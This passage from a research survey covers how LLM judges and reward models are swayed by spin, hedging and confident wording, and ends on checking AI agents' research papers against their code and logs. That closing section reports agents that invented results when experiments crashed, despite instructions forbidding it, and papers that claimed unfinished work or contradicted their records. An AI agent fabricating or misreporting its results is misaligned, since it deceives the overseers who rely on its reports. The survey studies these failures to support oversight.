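They repeated the experiment with 150 spun abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin, and no human experts rated them. The table shows the average gap in benefit ratings between spun and unspun versions.

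| Request | 30 cancer pairs | 150 pairs from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the benefit | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Rate it, given the correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Rate it, given the model's own label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Look for spin, then rate it | 1.14 | Between 1.05 and 1.99 |

Giving the models the correct label helped in both experiments, but an overseer who already had correct labels would have little need for a model to detect spin. Giving a model its own label helped with the cancer abstracts but made no difference with the second set. The models were also worse at detecting spin in the second set, with an average accuracy of 60%, which means many of their own labels were wrong.

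When the model looked for spin first, the gap for the cancer trials fell to 1.14, fairly close to the experts' 0.71. However, all these requests told the model to treat spun abstracts with more scepticism. A model could follow that instruction by deducting a few points whenever it saw the word "spin", without examining the trial's results any more carefully. Researchers could test this by attaching a false "contains spin" label to the rewritten abstracts. If the ratings fell just as far, the model would be responding to the label rather than the evidence.

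The benefit can be uneven. For one pair, GPT-4o Mini rated the spun version 7 and the rewrite 3. With its own labels, it rated them 7 and 2, widening the gap from 4 points to 5. When it looked for spin first, it rated them 4 and 2, a gap of only 2 points.

### What newer studies add

All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier and had to give a score without explanation. Current models that reason before answering might do much better, but nobody seems to have repeated the rating experiment with them. The later studies of spin measure something else.

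*Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* reports 95.8% accuracy at detecting spin in 60 abstracts with known labels. The model caught every spun abstract and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. It detected spin well, but this doesn't show whether it would discount the spin when rating a treatment. Ajdovec and colleagues tested small models on an even narrower skill, telling whether the outcome a trial reported matched the one it had planned to measure. OLMo, one of the four models, repeatedly and wrongly accepted outcomes that the trial had reported only in part. When the researchers told the models to insist on a complete match, Llama 3 8B became so strict that it recognised only a third of the true matches.

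The most encouraging result comes from Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*. They gave three OpenAI models the abstracts of 250 cancer trials and asked whether each trial had met its primary end point. The best model, o1, was right 97% of the time when given the title and full abstract, and 92% when given only the conclusions. Its scores imply that it mistook about 3 of the 104 failed trials for successes when given the title and full abstract, and about 12 when given only the conclusions.

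Ten failed trials misled o1 when it was given only the conclusions, but not when it was given the full abstract. Six of the conclusions didn't mention the primary end point. Another reported an improvement in a subgroup, and one mixed primary and secondary end points without distinguishing them. The other two weren't really spun. They correctly named the better treatment, but o1 apparently failed to identify it as the control group's treatment.

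Koechli and colleagues had not selected these trials for spin, and it is easier to judge whether a trial met its end point than whether a treatment would help patients. Still, the result suggests that an overseer could reduce the effect of overstatement by replacing a broad question such as "is this treatment any good?" with a narrow one that the evidence settles, and by showing the model the results as well as the conclusions.

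### When the user wants help

A request for help may also make a model less likely to mention the limits of the evidence. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested this in Japanese on four models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its six scenarios were about companies that had adopted AI, and each included data that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. Each scenario had an academic version, which told the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", and an advisory version, in which a manager wanted help with a decision or a proposal.

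Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answers from 0 to 3. Okumura counted an answer as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific problem, such as reverse causation. Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of academic answers were cautious, compared with 7% to 18% of advisory answers. After Okumura asked the models, in a single sentence, to reconsider their advice from the perspective of causal relationships, the share of cautious answers rose to between 73% and 100%.

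Okumura concludes that the models have the ability but suppress it when a user wants practical help. The prompts only partly support this, because five of the six advisory versions left out the data. In one academic version, for example, the model read that a department had held fewer meetings and completed more tasks after adopting AI agents. In the advisory version, the user said only that the company would like to adopt such agents and asked where to start. Each request was a new conversation, so when the model answered the advisory version, it had not seen the correlation it was supposed to be cautious about.

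Only one of the six advisory prompts gave any data, a 40% fall in the time consultants took to write reports. On that prompt, the two Claude models and GPT-5.5 were cautious in all 30 of their answers, and Gemini in 4 out of 10. On the other five, the four models together were cautious in 1 answer out of 200. But the prompt with data also included the question "how should we judge this?", while the others were requests for a plan or a persuasive case. Either difference could explain the result.

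The results show that these fairly recent models rarely bring up causation on their own. If a manager asks how to persuade the board that AI speeds up decisions, a good adviser would want to know what evidence the company has. The models could evidently discuss such evidence well, but mostly did so only when someone mentioned causes. A test of whether helpfulness makes the models less cautious would have to include the same data in each advisory prompt as in its academic version.

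### True sentences that mislead

A text can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, as the write-up of the nurses' survey did by leaving out the sick days. Suppose researchers measure ten independent outcomes of a treatment that does nothing, and test each with a 5% false positive rate. The probability that at least one outcome looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If they report only that outcome, each sentence of their report can be accurate, but a reader who doesn't know about the other nine will have far too much confidence in the treatment.

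A system that checks one sentence at a time will miss overstatement caused by omitting evidence, because the evidence supports each sentence. The reader draws a conclusion from the whole text, such as "this treatment works", that may not appear in any sentence. If H is that conclusion, the text is fair only if P(H | text) is close to P(H | all the evidence). To check that, a judge needs the omitted evidence and has to consider the text as a whole.

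*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measures how much models slant true information when they have a goal. Each of its 160 invented scenarios gives a model three favourable and three unfavourable facts about something like an insurance plan or an investment fund. The model writes a short summary for someone who has to make a decision, once with neutral instructions and once in a role with a goal, such as increasing enrolment in the plan. Neither set of instructions tells it to hide or distort anything.

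The 12 models left out very little. When given a goal, they included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones, compared with 99.3% and 99.6% without one. The goal had more effect on order and wording. Each pairing of a favourable fact with an unfavourable one scored 1 if the favourable fact came first, 0 if it came second, and ½ if both appeared in the same sentence. A goal raised the average score by 0.11, roughly equivalent to moving the favourable fact first in one pair out of nine. Wording was scored from −1 (unfavourable to the goal) to 1 (favourable), and the average rose by 0.20. The wording shifted significantly in all 12 models, and the order in 11.

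One of six facts about an insurance plan was a yearly limit of $8,900 on what the family would have to pay. The neutral summary described this limit as high, while the summary written to increase enrolment called it "just $8,900". The plan covered care outside its network only in emergencies. The enrolment summary called this an "emergency safety net" and added that it kept premiums low. A sentence-by-sentence check should catch the remark about premiums, since none of the six facts mentions them, but it would probably pass "just $8,900" because the figure is correct.

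The low rate of omission may not carry over to research papers. A model can easily fit six short facts into a summary, but a study may have hundreds of results, and its author has to leave most of them out.

Giannouris and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3 8B, to score the wording, so they also checked whether people found the slanted summaries misleading. Two people compared 50 pairs of summaries with the full list of facts and decided which version, if either, gave a better impression than the facts justified. For the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, 56% of their judgments picked the version written with a goal. For the 25 lowest-scoring pairs, the figure was 14%. The scores therefore reflect something people notice, although the two people often saw no problem even in the most slanted pairs.

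When two small models were also told not to soften or amplify any fact, their wording shifted almost two-thirds less. JANUS tests models only as writers, so it doesn't show whether a model acting as a judge would notice the slant. A judge would need at least all six facts and the question about overall impression that the two people answered.

### Models that audit their own claims

If a model can recognise unsupported claims when asked, a developer might have it check its own writing. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tests this with MirageBench, a set of tasks in which a model writes about its user. The model gets only three facts about the user, for instance that they are a software engineer, went rock climbing last weekend and have a cat. It then has to, for example, suggest a birthday present, write a letter of recommendation or describe the user's home.

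Afterwards, the model lists the claims it made about the user and sorts them into four groups: stated in the facts, a reasonable inference, a stereotype, or invented. An outside judge, Claude Opus 4.7, does the same. Stereotypes and invented claims count as unsupported. By the judge's count, 35% to 49% of claims were unsupported, depending on the model. An independent annotator labelled 400 of the claims and agreed with the judge about whether they were supported in 95% of cases.

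These rates depend heavily on the task. They were 58% for describing the user's home, which invites guessing, and 27% for choosing a present. The judge also had to ignore what the request itself revealed, so if a user asked for a weekend itinerary, the claim that the user was planning a trip still counted as unsupported.

The table compares the two audits for six of the 12 models.

| Model | Unsupported, by its own audit | Unsupported, by the outside judge |
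|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Qwen3 8B reported the fewest unsupported claims but had the most. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two audits was −0.60, so models that reported fewer problems tended to have more. With only 12 models, this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval −0.90 to 0.06). The results show that self-reports are a poor way to compare models, but not that they reliably rank models in reverse.

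Sun and colleagues suggest that the models differ in how strictly they label their own claims. Kimi labels many of its inferences as unsupported, while Qwen3 8B labels nearly all of its own as reasonable. In signal detection terms, the models have different thresholds, so differences in their self-reported rates largely reflect those thresholds.

A model's threshold matters less when we compare its answers only with one another. The researchers split each model's answers into a better and a worse half according to the judge. They then calculated how often the model reported a higher share of unsupported claims when auditing an answer from the worse half than when auditing one from the better half. Guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 58% for Qwen3 8B to 83% for Qwen3.6 Plus. These figures may understate how well the models audit themselves, because the model and the judge listed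 the claims separately. GPT-5.5 listed about 34 claims per answer, while the judge listed about 12 for the same text.

The models made far fewer mistakes when the researchers asked them what they could infer from the three facts and why. The judge found 0.7% to 4.6% of those inferences incorrect. This task was easier because a model could stick to safe inferences and didn't have to describe a home it knew nothing about.

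A developer could use a model's audit to decide which of its answers a person should check first. With Qwen3 8B, this would work only slightly better than picking answers at random.

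## How confident wording changes a model's verdict

A reliable judge changes its verdict when the claim or the evidence changes, but not when an author just sounds more or less sure. Researchers have tested this by adding hedges ("may", "I'm not sure") or boosters ("clearly", "certainly") to texts while trying to keep everything else the same. Most models give the hedged version a lower score. The evidence that they reward boosters is much weaker, and in some tests boosters lowered scores.

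### Short answers

The simplest case is a one-line answer to a factual question. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a test called EMBER. Its larger part has 2,000 answers written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, each with a reference answer and a human verdict on whether it is right. GPT-4o made two more versions of each answer, one with a booster such as "I am confident that" and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". People then corrected any that sounded unnatural.

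The judge is given the question, the reference answer and one version, and labels that version correct or incorrect. How sure the answer sounds should not affect the label, because the reference determines whether the answer is correct. The table shows how often five judges accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

| Judge | With a booster | Plain | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 95% | 48% |
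| Llama 3 70B | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78% | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 93% | 74% |

Most of the judges did best with plain answers, slightly worse with boosters and worst with hedges. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception. Hedges made most judges reject more of the wrong answers, so part of the effect comes from a stricter threshold. But GPT-4o also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 2.4 for plain answers and 1.8 for hedged ones.

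The other part of EMBER has 823 instructions, each with a correct and an incorrect response, and the judge must pick the correct one. When only the correct response contained a hedge, Llama 3 8B picked it 47% of the time, down from 77% when both were plainly worded. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 93% to 88%, so a judge that is badly affected in one task may be fairly robust in another.

The researchers also had Llama 3 70B compare the outputs of a stronger and a weaker GPT model. It chose the stronger model's output 59% of the time, but only 23% of the time after they added hedges to that output. A developer who ranked models this way would place the stronger model below the weaker one if only the stronger one hedged.

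### Reward models

Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, so that it gives high scores to the kind of response people prefer. They then use its scores to train a chatbot, which can pick up the reward model's biases.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant on questions about capital cities, with responses in 30 common wordings. Plain wordings scored 4.03 on average, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86, the same order as in EMBER.

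Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested numerical confidence scores instead of confident wording. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to responses that people had already sorted into better and worse. When two responses differed only in this line, the reward models they tested favoured the one with the higher score, even if the response was bad. When the better response had a low score and the worse one a high score, the models chose the worse one much more often than they did without the scores.

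The team tried two corrections. One was to train the reward model further, on examples in which a good response should score higher with high confidence and a bad one should score higher with low confidence. The other left the reward model alone and adjusted its scores while the chatbot was being trained:

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the response without its confidence line, Δ is a running average of recent scores, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is set to 2. If a response scores one point above the average, stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward, and stating 0.1 subtracts 0.8. For a response one point below the average, the signs reverse, so high confidence raises the reward only when the response scores above the average.

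Both corrections brought the chatbots' stated confidence closer to their real accuracy. With Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, the first correction reduced the average gap between the two by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. But "better than usual" still depends on the reward model's scores, so if the reward model scores a wrong answer too highly, the chatbot learns to be confident in that answer.

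### The order an unbiased model should follow

By March 2026 reward models had improved a great deal, but the dislike of hedges remained. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. They began by stating how an unbiased model that is competent at a task should rank four versions of an answer:

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

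C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, and U is the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A plain correct answer should rank first and a hedged correct answer second. A hedged incorrect answer should rank above a plain incorrect one because it at least warns the reader.

The models often did not follow this order. They generally preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the team hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

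The researchers then removed much of this bias without retraining the models. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from it. The team averaged these lists for hedged answers and for the same answers without hedges, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p that stands roughly for "sounds uncertain". They subtracted that part from every response before scoring it:

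h′ = h − (p · h)p

The table shows by how many percentage points a hedge lowered each model's accuracy, averaged over four sets of questions. A negative number means the hedge raised accuracy.

| Reward model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

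The correction left average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, unchanged at 70.1%. The corrected models still responded to hedges roughly as they should. When a model could already identify the correct answer, it usually preferred the unhedged version, and this held in all 20 combinations of model and question set. When it couldn't, it preferred the hedged version in 18 of the 20.

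Removing too much can make a model worse. In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues measured how strongly the models' preference for higher stated confidence correlated with their ability to answer the question correctly. Removing the directions for "low", "medium" and "high" confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. But it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had started with the highest. The removal apparently deleted something useful that model had learned about confidence. Removing only half of each direction avoided the loss.

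Most of these tests used questions with checkable answers and put the hedge in a separate remark before the answer. In scientific writing, the hedge is often part of the claim itself, so a model judging overstatement has to notice it. Nobody has shown that a model can still notice these hedges as reliably after this correction.

### The same paper, confident or hedged

In October 2026, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues tested in *Style over Substance?* whether wording matters less when a judge has a whole paper to go on instead of a one-line answer. They used 504 papers submitted to ICLR, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident version and a hedged version, with instructions to keep the results and the substance of every claim. Six LLMs reviewed the versions one at a time and rated them from 1 to 10.

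The table shows how often each version of a paper got the higher rating, and how often a reviewer would have accepted only one version, counting a rating of 5 or more as acceptance. The remaining papers were ties.

| Reviewer | Confident version rated higher | Hedged version rated higher | Only confident version accepted | Only hedged version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
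| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Each of the six reviewers favoured the confident version by a statistically significant margin. Gemma and Qwen almost never changed a decision, but only because they gave nearly every paper a high rating.

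Some of the changed decisions are noise. Gemini's ratings of the same paper typically varied by more than a point from one run to the next, compared with about half a point for GPT-5.5 and Claude. Claude Opus 5 had also rewritten each paper in two other versions, one resembling the English of native speakers and one that of non-native speakers, without adding mistakes. Gemini showed no preference between these two versions, yet it accepted only the native one for 11.1% of papers and only the non-native one for 10.9%. Most of its changed decisions in the table therefore probably have little to do with confidence, and the net difference of 5 percentage points is the better measure. For Claude Sonnet, the net difference is 18 points.

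In 85% of cases, the ratings for the two versions of a paper differed by no more than one point. A one-point difference is still enough to change the decision on a borderline paper.

The reviewers also scored each paper on separate criteria, including evidence, where the instructions included the question "Do the experiments convincingly support the claims?" All six tended to give the confident version a higher evidence score, apparently because they treated the authors' confidence as evidence. If anything, the scores should have gone the other way, since the experiments were the same and a cautious claim needs less support. This is the most worrying result in the study for anyone who wants to use these models to detect overstatement.

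A model can agree closely with human reviewers and still be swayed by confident wording. On the original papers, Claude Sonnet's ratings were closer to the average human rating than an individual human reviewer's were, but Sonnet was also one of the models most affected by wording.

These results differ from those of Chen, Chen and colleagues, whose judges changed their verdict for only 21% of deleted hedges. The reason may be that those judges had to notice one missing word in one claim, while the hedged papers contained so many hedges that a reviewer could hardly miss them.

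### A penalty for hedges or a reward for boosters?

A preference for the confident version could mean that the reviewers like boosters, dislike hedges, or both. Macharla Vasu and colleagues therefore had the same models review the original papers too. These are the average ratings:

| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
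| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six reviewers rated the hedged versions significantly lower than the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma rated the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, and the difference was about a tenth of a point. Claude and Gemini rated the confident versions lower.

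However, the hedged versions also differed much more from the originals than the confident versions did. They had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. A 6,000-word paper would therefore have about 82 hedges instead of 9, while its confident version would lose about 4 hedges and gain about 8 boosters. Such a small change would probably have a small effect, so comparing the confident versions with the originals doesn't show how the reviewers would respond to a paper full of boosters.

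The rewriting also removed all references to appendices, which the reviewers never saw. A paper that points to further experiments in an appendix may seem better supported than one that doesn't. This could be one reason Gemini rated both new versions at least half a point below the original.

Another experiment avoids these problems by changing hedges and boosters separately. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini reviewed the papers. The table compares each edited paper with the version it came from.

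| Change | GPT-5.5: higher / lower | Claude Sonnet 4.6: higher / lower | Gemini 3.5 Flash: higher / lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges added to the confident version | 7% / 23% | 6% / 39% | 26% / 40% |
| Boosters removed from the confident version | 14% / 15% | 14% / 23% | 28% / 31% |
| Boosters added to the hedged version | 7% / 21% | 12% / 23% | 22% / 37% |

Adding hedges lowered the ratings of all three reviewers. Removing boosters had a clear effect only on Claude. Adding boosters to the hedged version lowered ratings further, perhaps because a text that is both doubtful and emphatic reads strangely. A program made these changes using word lists and simple rules, so clumsy sentences may account for some of the lower ratings. Still, the results fit the comparison with the originals. The penalty for hedging is well supported, but a reward for boosting is small and appears only in some models.

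### Evidence, novelty and scope

Authors can also sound confident by stressing how new their work is or how widely it applies. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang et al., August 2026) tested six features of presentation on 120 ICLR papers chosen to cover the whole range of human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced 4,080 rewrites. Of these, 2,880 changed a single feature in one direction, and the rest combined several changes or repeated the rewriting. Five LLMs then reviewed the rewrites.

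The table gives the average change in rating from the original paper.

| Feature | Stronger version | Change | Weaker version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Stresses the reported comparisons | +0.29 | Plays them down | −0.30 |
| Novelty | Claims it assertively | +0.19 | Claims it cautiously | −0.35 |
| Scope | Describes it broadly | +0.14 | Ties it to the settings tested | −0.29 |
| Contributions | Points them out | +0.19 | Works them into the text | +0.05 |
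| Technical style | More formal | +0.14 | Plainer | +0.03 |
| Language | More complex | +0.02 | Simpler | +0.01 |

The first three features mattered most. A rating of 6 or more was 13 percentage points more likely for the version that stressed the evidence than for the one that played it down. The gap was 12 points for novelty and 9 for scope. For novelty and scope, the loss from cautious wording was about twice the gain from bold wording. This matches the October study, although different models did the rewriting and most of the reviewers were different.

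Wording that limits a claim's scope, such as "on the three datasets we tested", lowered papers' ratings on average, even though it describes the evidence accurately.

The effect of stressing the evidence is less clearly a mistake. A rewrite that points out that a method beat its rivals on nine of ten tests may show a reviewer a result they would otherwise have missed in a table. The August study also controlled content less tightly. The rewriting models could reorganise the text and change captions and tables. They had instructions to preserve the findings, but the automatic checks covered only things such as citations, labels and code. Some of the changes in rating may therefore reflect real differences in what the reviewers learned from a paper.

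The six separate gains for the stronger versions add up to 0.96 points, but making all six changes at once raised ratings by only 0.20 on average. Nearly all of that increase came from Claude Opus 4.8's rewrites. Papers that GPT-5.5 rewrote with all six changes gained only 0.03.

Li and colleagues also gave the reviewers stricter instructions to reserve high ratings for concrete evidence and not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. Average ratings fell by 1.36 points, but the effect of wording didn't consistently shrink. The average gap between the two evidence versions grew from 0.46 to 0.72 points. In signal detection terms, the instructions shifted the reviewers' threshold, making them harsher, but didn't fix the underlying problem of their sensitivity to wording.

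### When a hedge should count against a claim

Authors often hedge because their support is weak. A reader who becomes more doubtful on seeing "may" or "appears to" is therefore not being foolish. How much more doubtful the reader should become depends on what else is known. Let S mean that a finding is sound, R the reported results and H the fact that the author hedged. Then

odds(S | R, H) = odds(S | R) × P(H | S, R) / P(H | not S, R)

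The last fraction is how often authors with these results hedge when their finding is sound, divided by how often they hedge when it isn't. If they hedge in 20% of the sound cases and 30% of the unsound ones, the fraction is two-thirds, and a hedge lowers the chance that a finding is sound from 50% to 40%. If the results already reveal everything the author knows, the hedge adds no information and the fraction is 1.

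In the question-answering part of EMBER, the fraction is 1 because the judge has the reference answer, so the penalty is an error. But if a reward model can't determine the capital of Mauritania, it may be reasonable for it to score an answer that begins "I'm not sure, but" lower than a plain answer.

Papers fall somewhere in between. The reviewer can read the results, but the author may know about failed experiments or fragile settings that the paper doesn't mention. In the October study, Claude Opus 5 added the extra hedges, so they didn't reflect the authors' doubts, but the reviewers couldn't know that. Some of the penalty may come from treating hedges as a sign of unreported problems, which works reasonably well on ordinary papers.

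Many of those hedges were also in places where a careful author wouldn't put them. When the researchers applied the same rewriting to passages of their own paper, one hedged result said that some changes in decisions "appear to be largely balanced", although anyone can check this count in a table. Hedging a plain count understates the evidence, and a human editor would probably object too.

Even so, penalizing hedges in general is a bad rule for judging whether evidence supports a claim. It lowers the rating of an author who correctly hedges a doubtful claim and favors one who states the same claim outright. If authors learn that reviewers penalize hedges, they have a reason to remove them, and the hedges that remain become an even worse guide to quality.

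A better test would vary the evidence as well as the wording, which neither experiment on papers did. Both aimed to keep every claim within its evidence, so neither directly shows that models prefer claims that exceed it. The study of spin in cancer trials comes closer because its abstracts did overstate the results, but its two versions also reported somewhat different results.

It is also hard to add hedges without changing the claim. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked their rewrites with AlignScore, a model that measures factual consistency from 0 to 1. The hedged papers scored 0.895 against the originals, and 0.935 after the researchers deleted the hedges and boosters. AlignScore evidently treats a hedge as part of the content, which is correct for a sentence such as "coffee may reduce headaches".

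### Human readers

Models' bias against hedges would matter less if people shared it to the same degree, since developers usually want a model judge's verdicts to match people's. The evidence on whether people share it is mixed.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* included a small test with human judges. Nine people assessed 100 of the EMBER answers, three people for each version, using the reference answers. They were right 87.3% of the time for both plain and boosted answers, and 87.0% for hedged ones. About 300 judgments per version are enough to rule out a drop as large as GPT-4o's 19 points, but not a drop of 4 or 5 points.

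Zhou and colleagues found signs of a human bias against hedging in the data used to train the OpenAssistant reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the responses people rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They showed no sign of liking boosters, which were also slightly more common in rejected responses. These were ordinary responses, not matched rewrites, so the hedged ones may also have been worse in other ways.

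The two findings can both be right. People who know the correct answer can ignore a hedge, but people choosing between two responses without knowing the correct answer have to use whatever clues they have, such as wording. LLM judges differ from people mainly when they are given the correct answer, because several of them still judge by the hedge instead.

Hedges can also help a reader decide whether to check an answer. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people saw the beginnings of a computer's answers to hard questions about capital cities and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on both boosted and plain answers about 90% of the time, but looked up about 90% of the hedged ones. So a plain statement already sounds confident to most people, and a system that drops its hedges gains trust even if it adds no boosters.

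When the computer hedged only its wrong answers, participants who got feedback made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, the computer gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 questions. Participants were then right on only 86% of the later questions, even though the computer's hedges and boosters had become accurate by then. When the computer instead hedged five correct answers early on, participants were right on 98% of the later questions. Too much hedging did less lasting damage than too much confidence, so a reward model that penalizes hedges pushes chatbots towards the more harmful mistake.

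### Why judges differ, and what their explanations are worth

The size of the penalty varied a lot between models, even on the same papers. This may be because some models detect hedges and others don't, or because they all detect hedges but give them different weight.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separated these two possibilities for a wide range of qualities. They had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes, such as detail, clarity and explicit uncertainty. Even when two judges preferred different responses overall, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given attribute. (This figure leaves out two judges whose answers depended heavily on the order of the responses.)

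The team then fitted a simple statistical model to predict each judge's overall choices from its answers about the attributes. The weights show how strongly each attribute was associated with the judge's choices. They were stable for each judge but differed considerably between judges. So two reviewers may well agree that one paper hedges more than another but disagree about how much that matters.

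Judges agreed much less on some of the attributes that matter most for deciding whether a claim is supported. When two judges disagreed overall, they agreed only 64% of the time on which response was more factually accurate, compared with 92% for harmfulness. Judges may agree more easily on how a text reads than on whether it is accurate.

Cao and colleagues also adjusted the judges by learning new weights from a set of reference choices, without retraining the models. Average agreement with those choices rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. In principle, a developer could use this method to reduce the influence of confident wording. But the reference choices would have to be free of the same bias, and the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined suggest that ordinary human choices may not be.

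Asking a judge to explain its verdict may not reveal whether wording influenced it. In the October study, the written reviews changed along with the ratings. Reviewers of the confident versions wrote more favourably about methodology, theory and contribution, as well as presentation. A reader of one of these reviews would see scientific reasons for the rating and no sign that the number of hedges had affected it.

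Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied such explanations using a set of 1,000 summaries, some from LLMs and some from older software that copies sentences from the source. They define a judge as "cue-invariant" if

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

where r is the judge's ranking, X is the source with its summaries, and C is anything irrelevant that the judge also sees. The explanation should stay the same too. To test this, the researchers added labels stating which kind of system had written each summary, swapped the labels, or attached official-looking badges that meant nothing. They also used length and confidence as cues. Confidence cues changed both the verdicts and the stated reasons, even when the two summaries were identical.

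One remedy is to make the judge record its evidence before it forms a preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, citing passages from the source. It can't change these notes later. It then scores the summaries using only the notes and ranks them by score. This made the judges considerably less sensitive to irrelevant cues.

The method probably works better against labels than against confident wording. A developer can hide a label while the judge takes notes, but hedges and boosters are part of the text it has to read. For a scientific paper, the developer could have the judge take notes on the methods and results before it sees the abstract or discussion, where authors make most of their claims. Confident wording in those sections then couldn't influence the notes.

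## Checking the claims of AI-written research against its records

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. When an AI agent (a model that runs programs and works through a long task by itself) finishes a project, an overseer often starts with the agent's written report and may look at nothing else.

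An AI agent can leave a much fuller record than most human researchers do, including its code, settings, logs and output files. These records can be used to check the tables in its paper. RIGOURATE can't make this check because it compares a claim only with the rest of the same paper.

### Four kinds of misreporting

| Kind | Example | Is the number in the agent's files? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented result | An experiment crashes and the agent makes up its results | Sometimes, if the agent wrote a program to generate them |
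| Misattributed number | The paper gives the old method's score as the new method's | Yes |
| Selective reporting | The agent trains the same model ten times and reports only the best run | Yes |
| Overstated conclusion | A method raises both accuracy and computing cost, and the paper claims better efficiency | Yes |

The efficiency example is a real case that *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) takes from an evaluation of The AI Scientist, an early research agent. The goal was to reduce computation without losing accuracy. Computation increased, but the agent's paper claimed "improved training efficiency" and cited the gain in accuracy.

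Picking the best of ten runs can make a method look better when it isn't, just as picking the best of ten outcomes can make a useless treatment look effective. If the runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will be about 1.5 points above the average.

### How often each kind occurs

In *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an LLM judge identified fabricated or invalid results in 8 of 10 tasks done by Claude Code running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Judging from the logs, the fabricated or invalid results may have occurred because the agent tended to generate plausible data when an experiment failed to run, even when its instructions explicitly forbade this. The model dates from early 2025, so the rate is a poor guide to current agents.

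Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested nine much newer agents. Ten scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and each agent attempted all of them. GPT-6 Astra then checked the 135 resulting papers against their records, and 114 failed the integrity check. The categories overlap:

| Problem | Papers |
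|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
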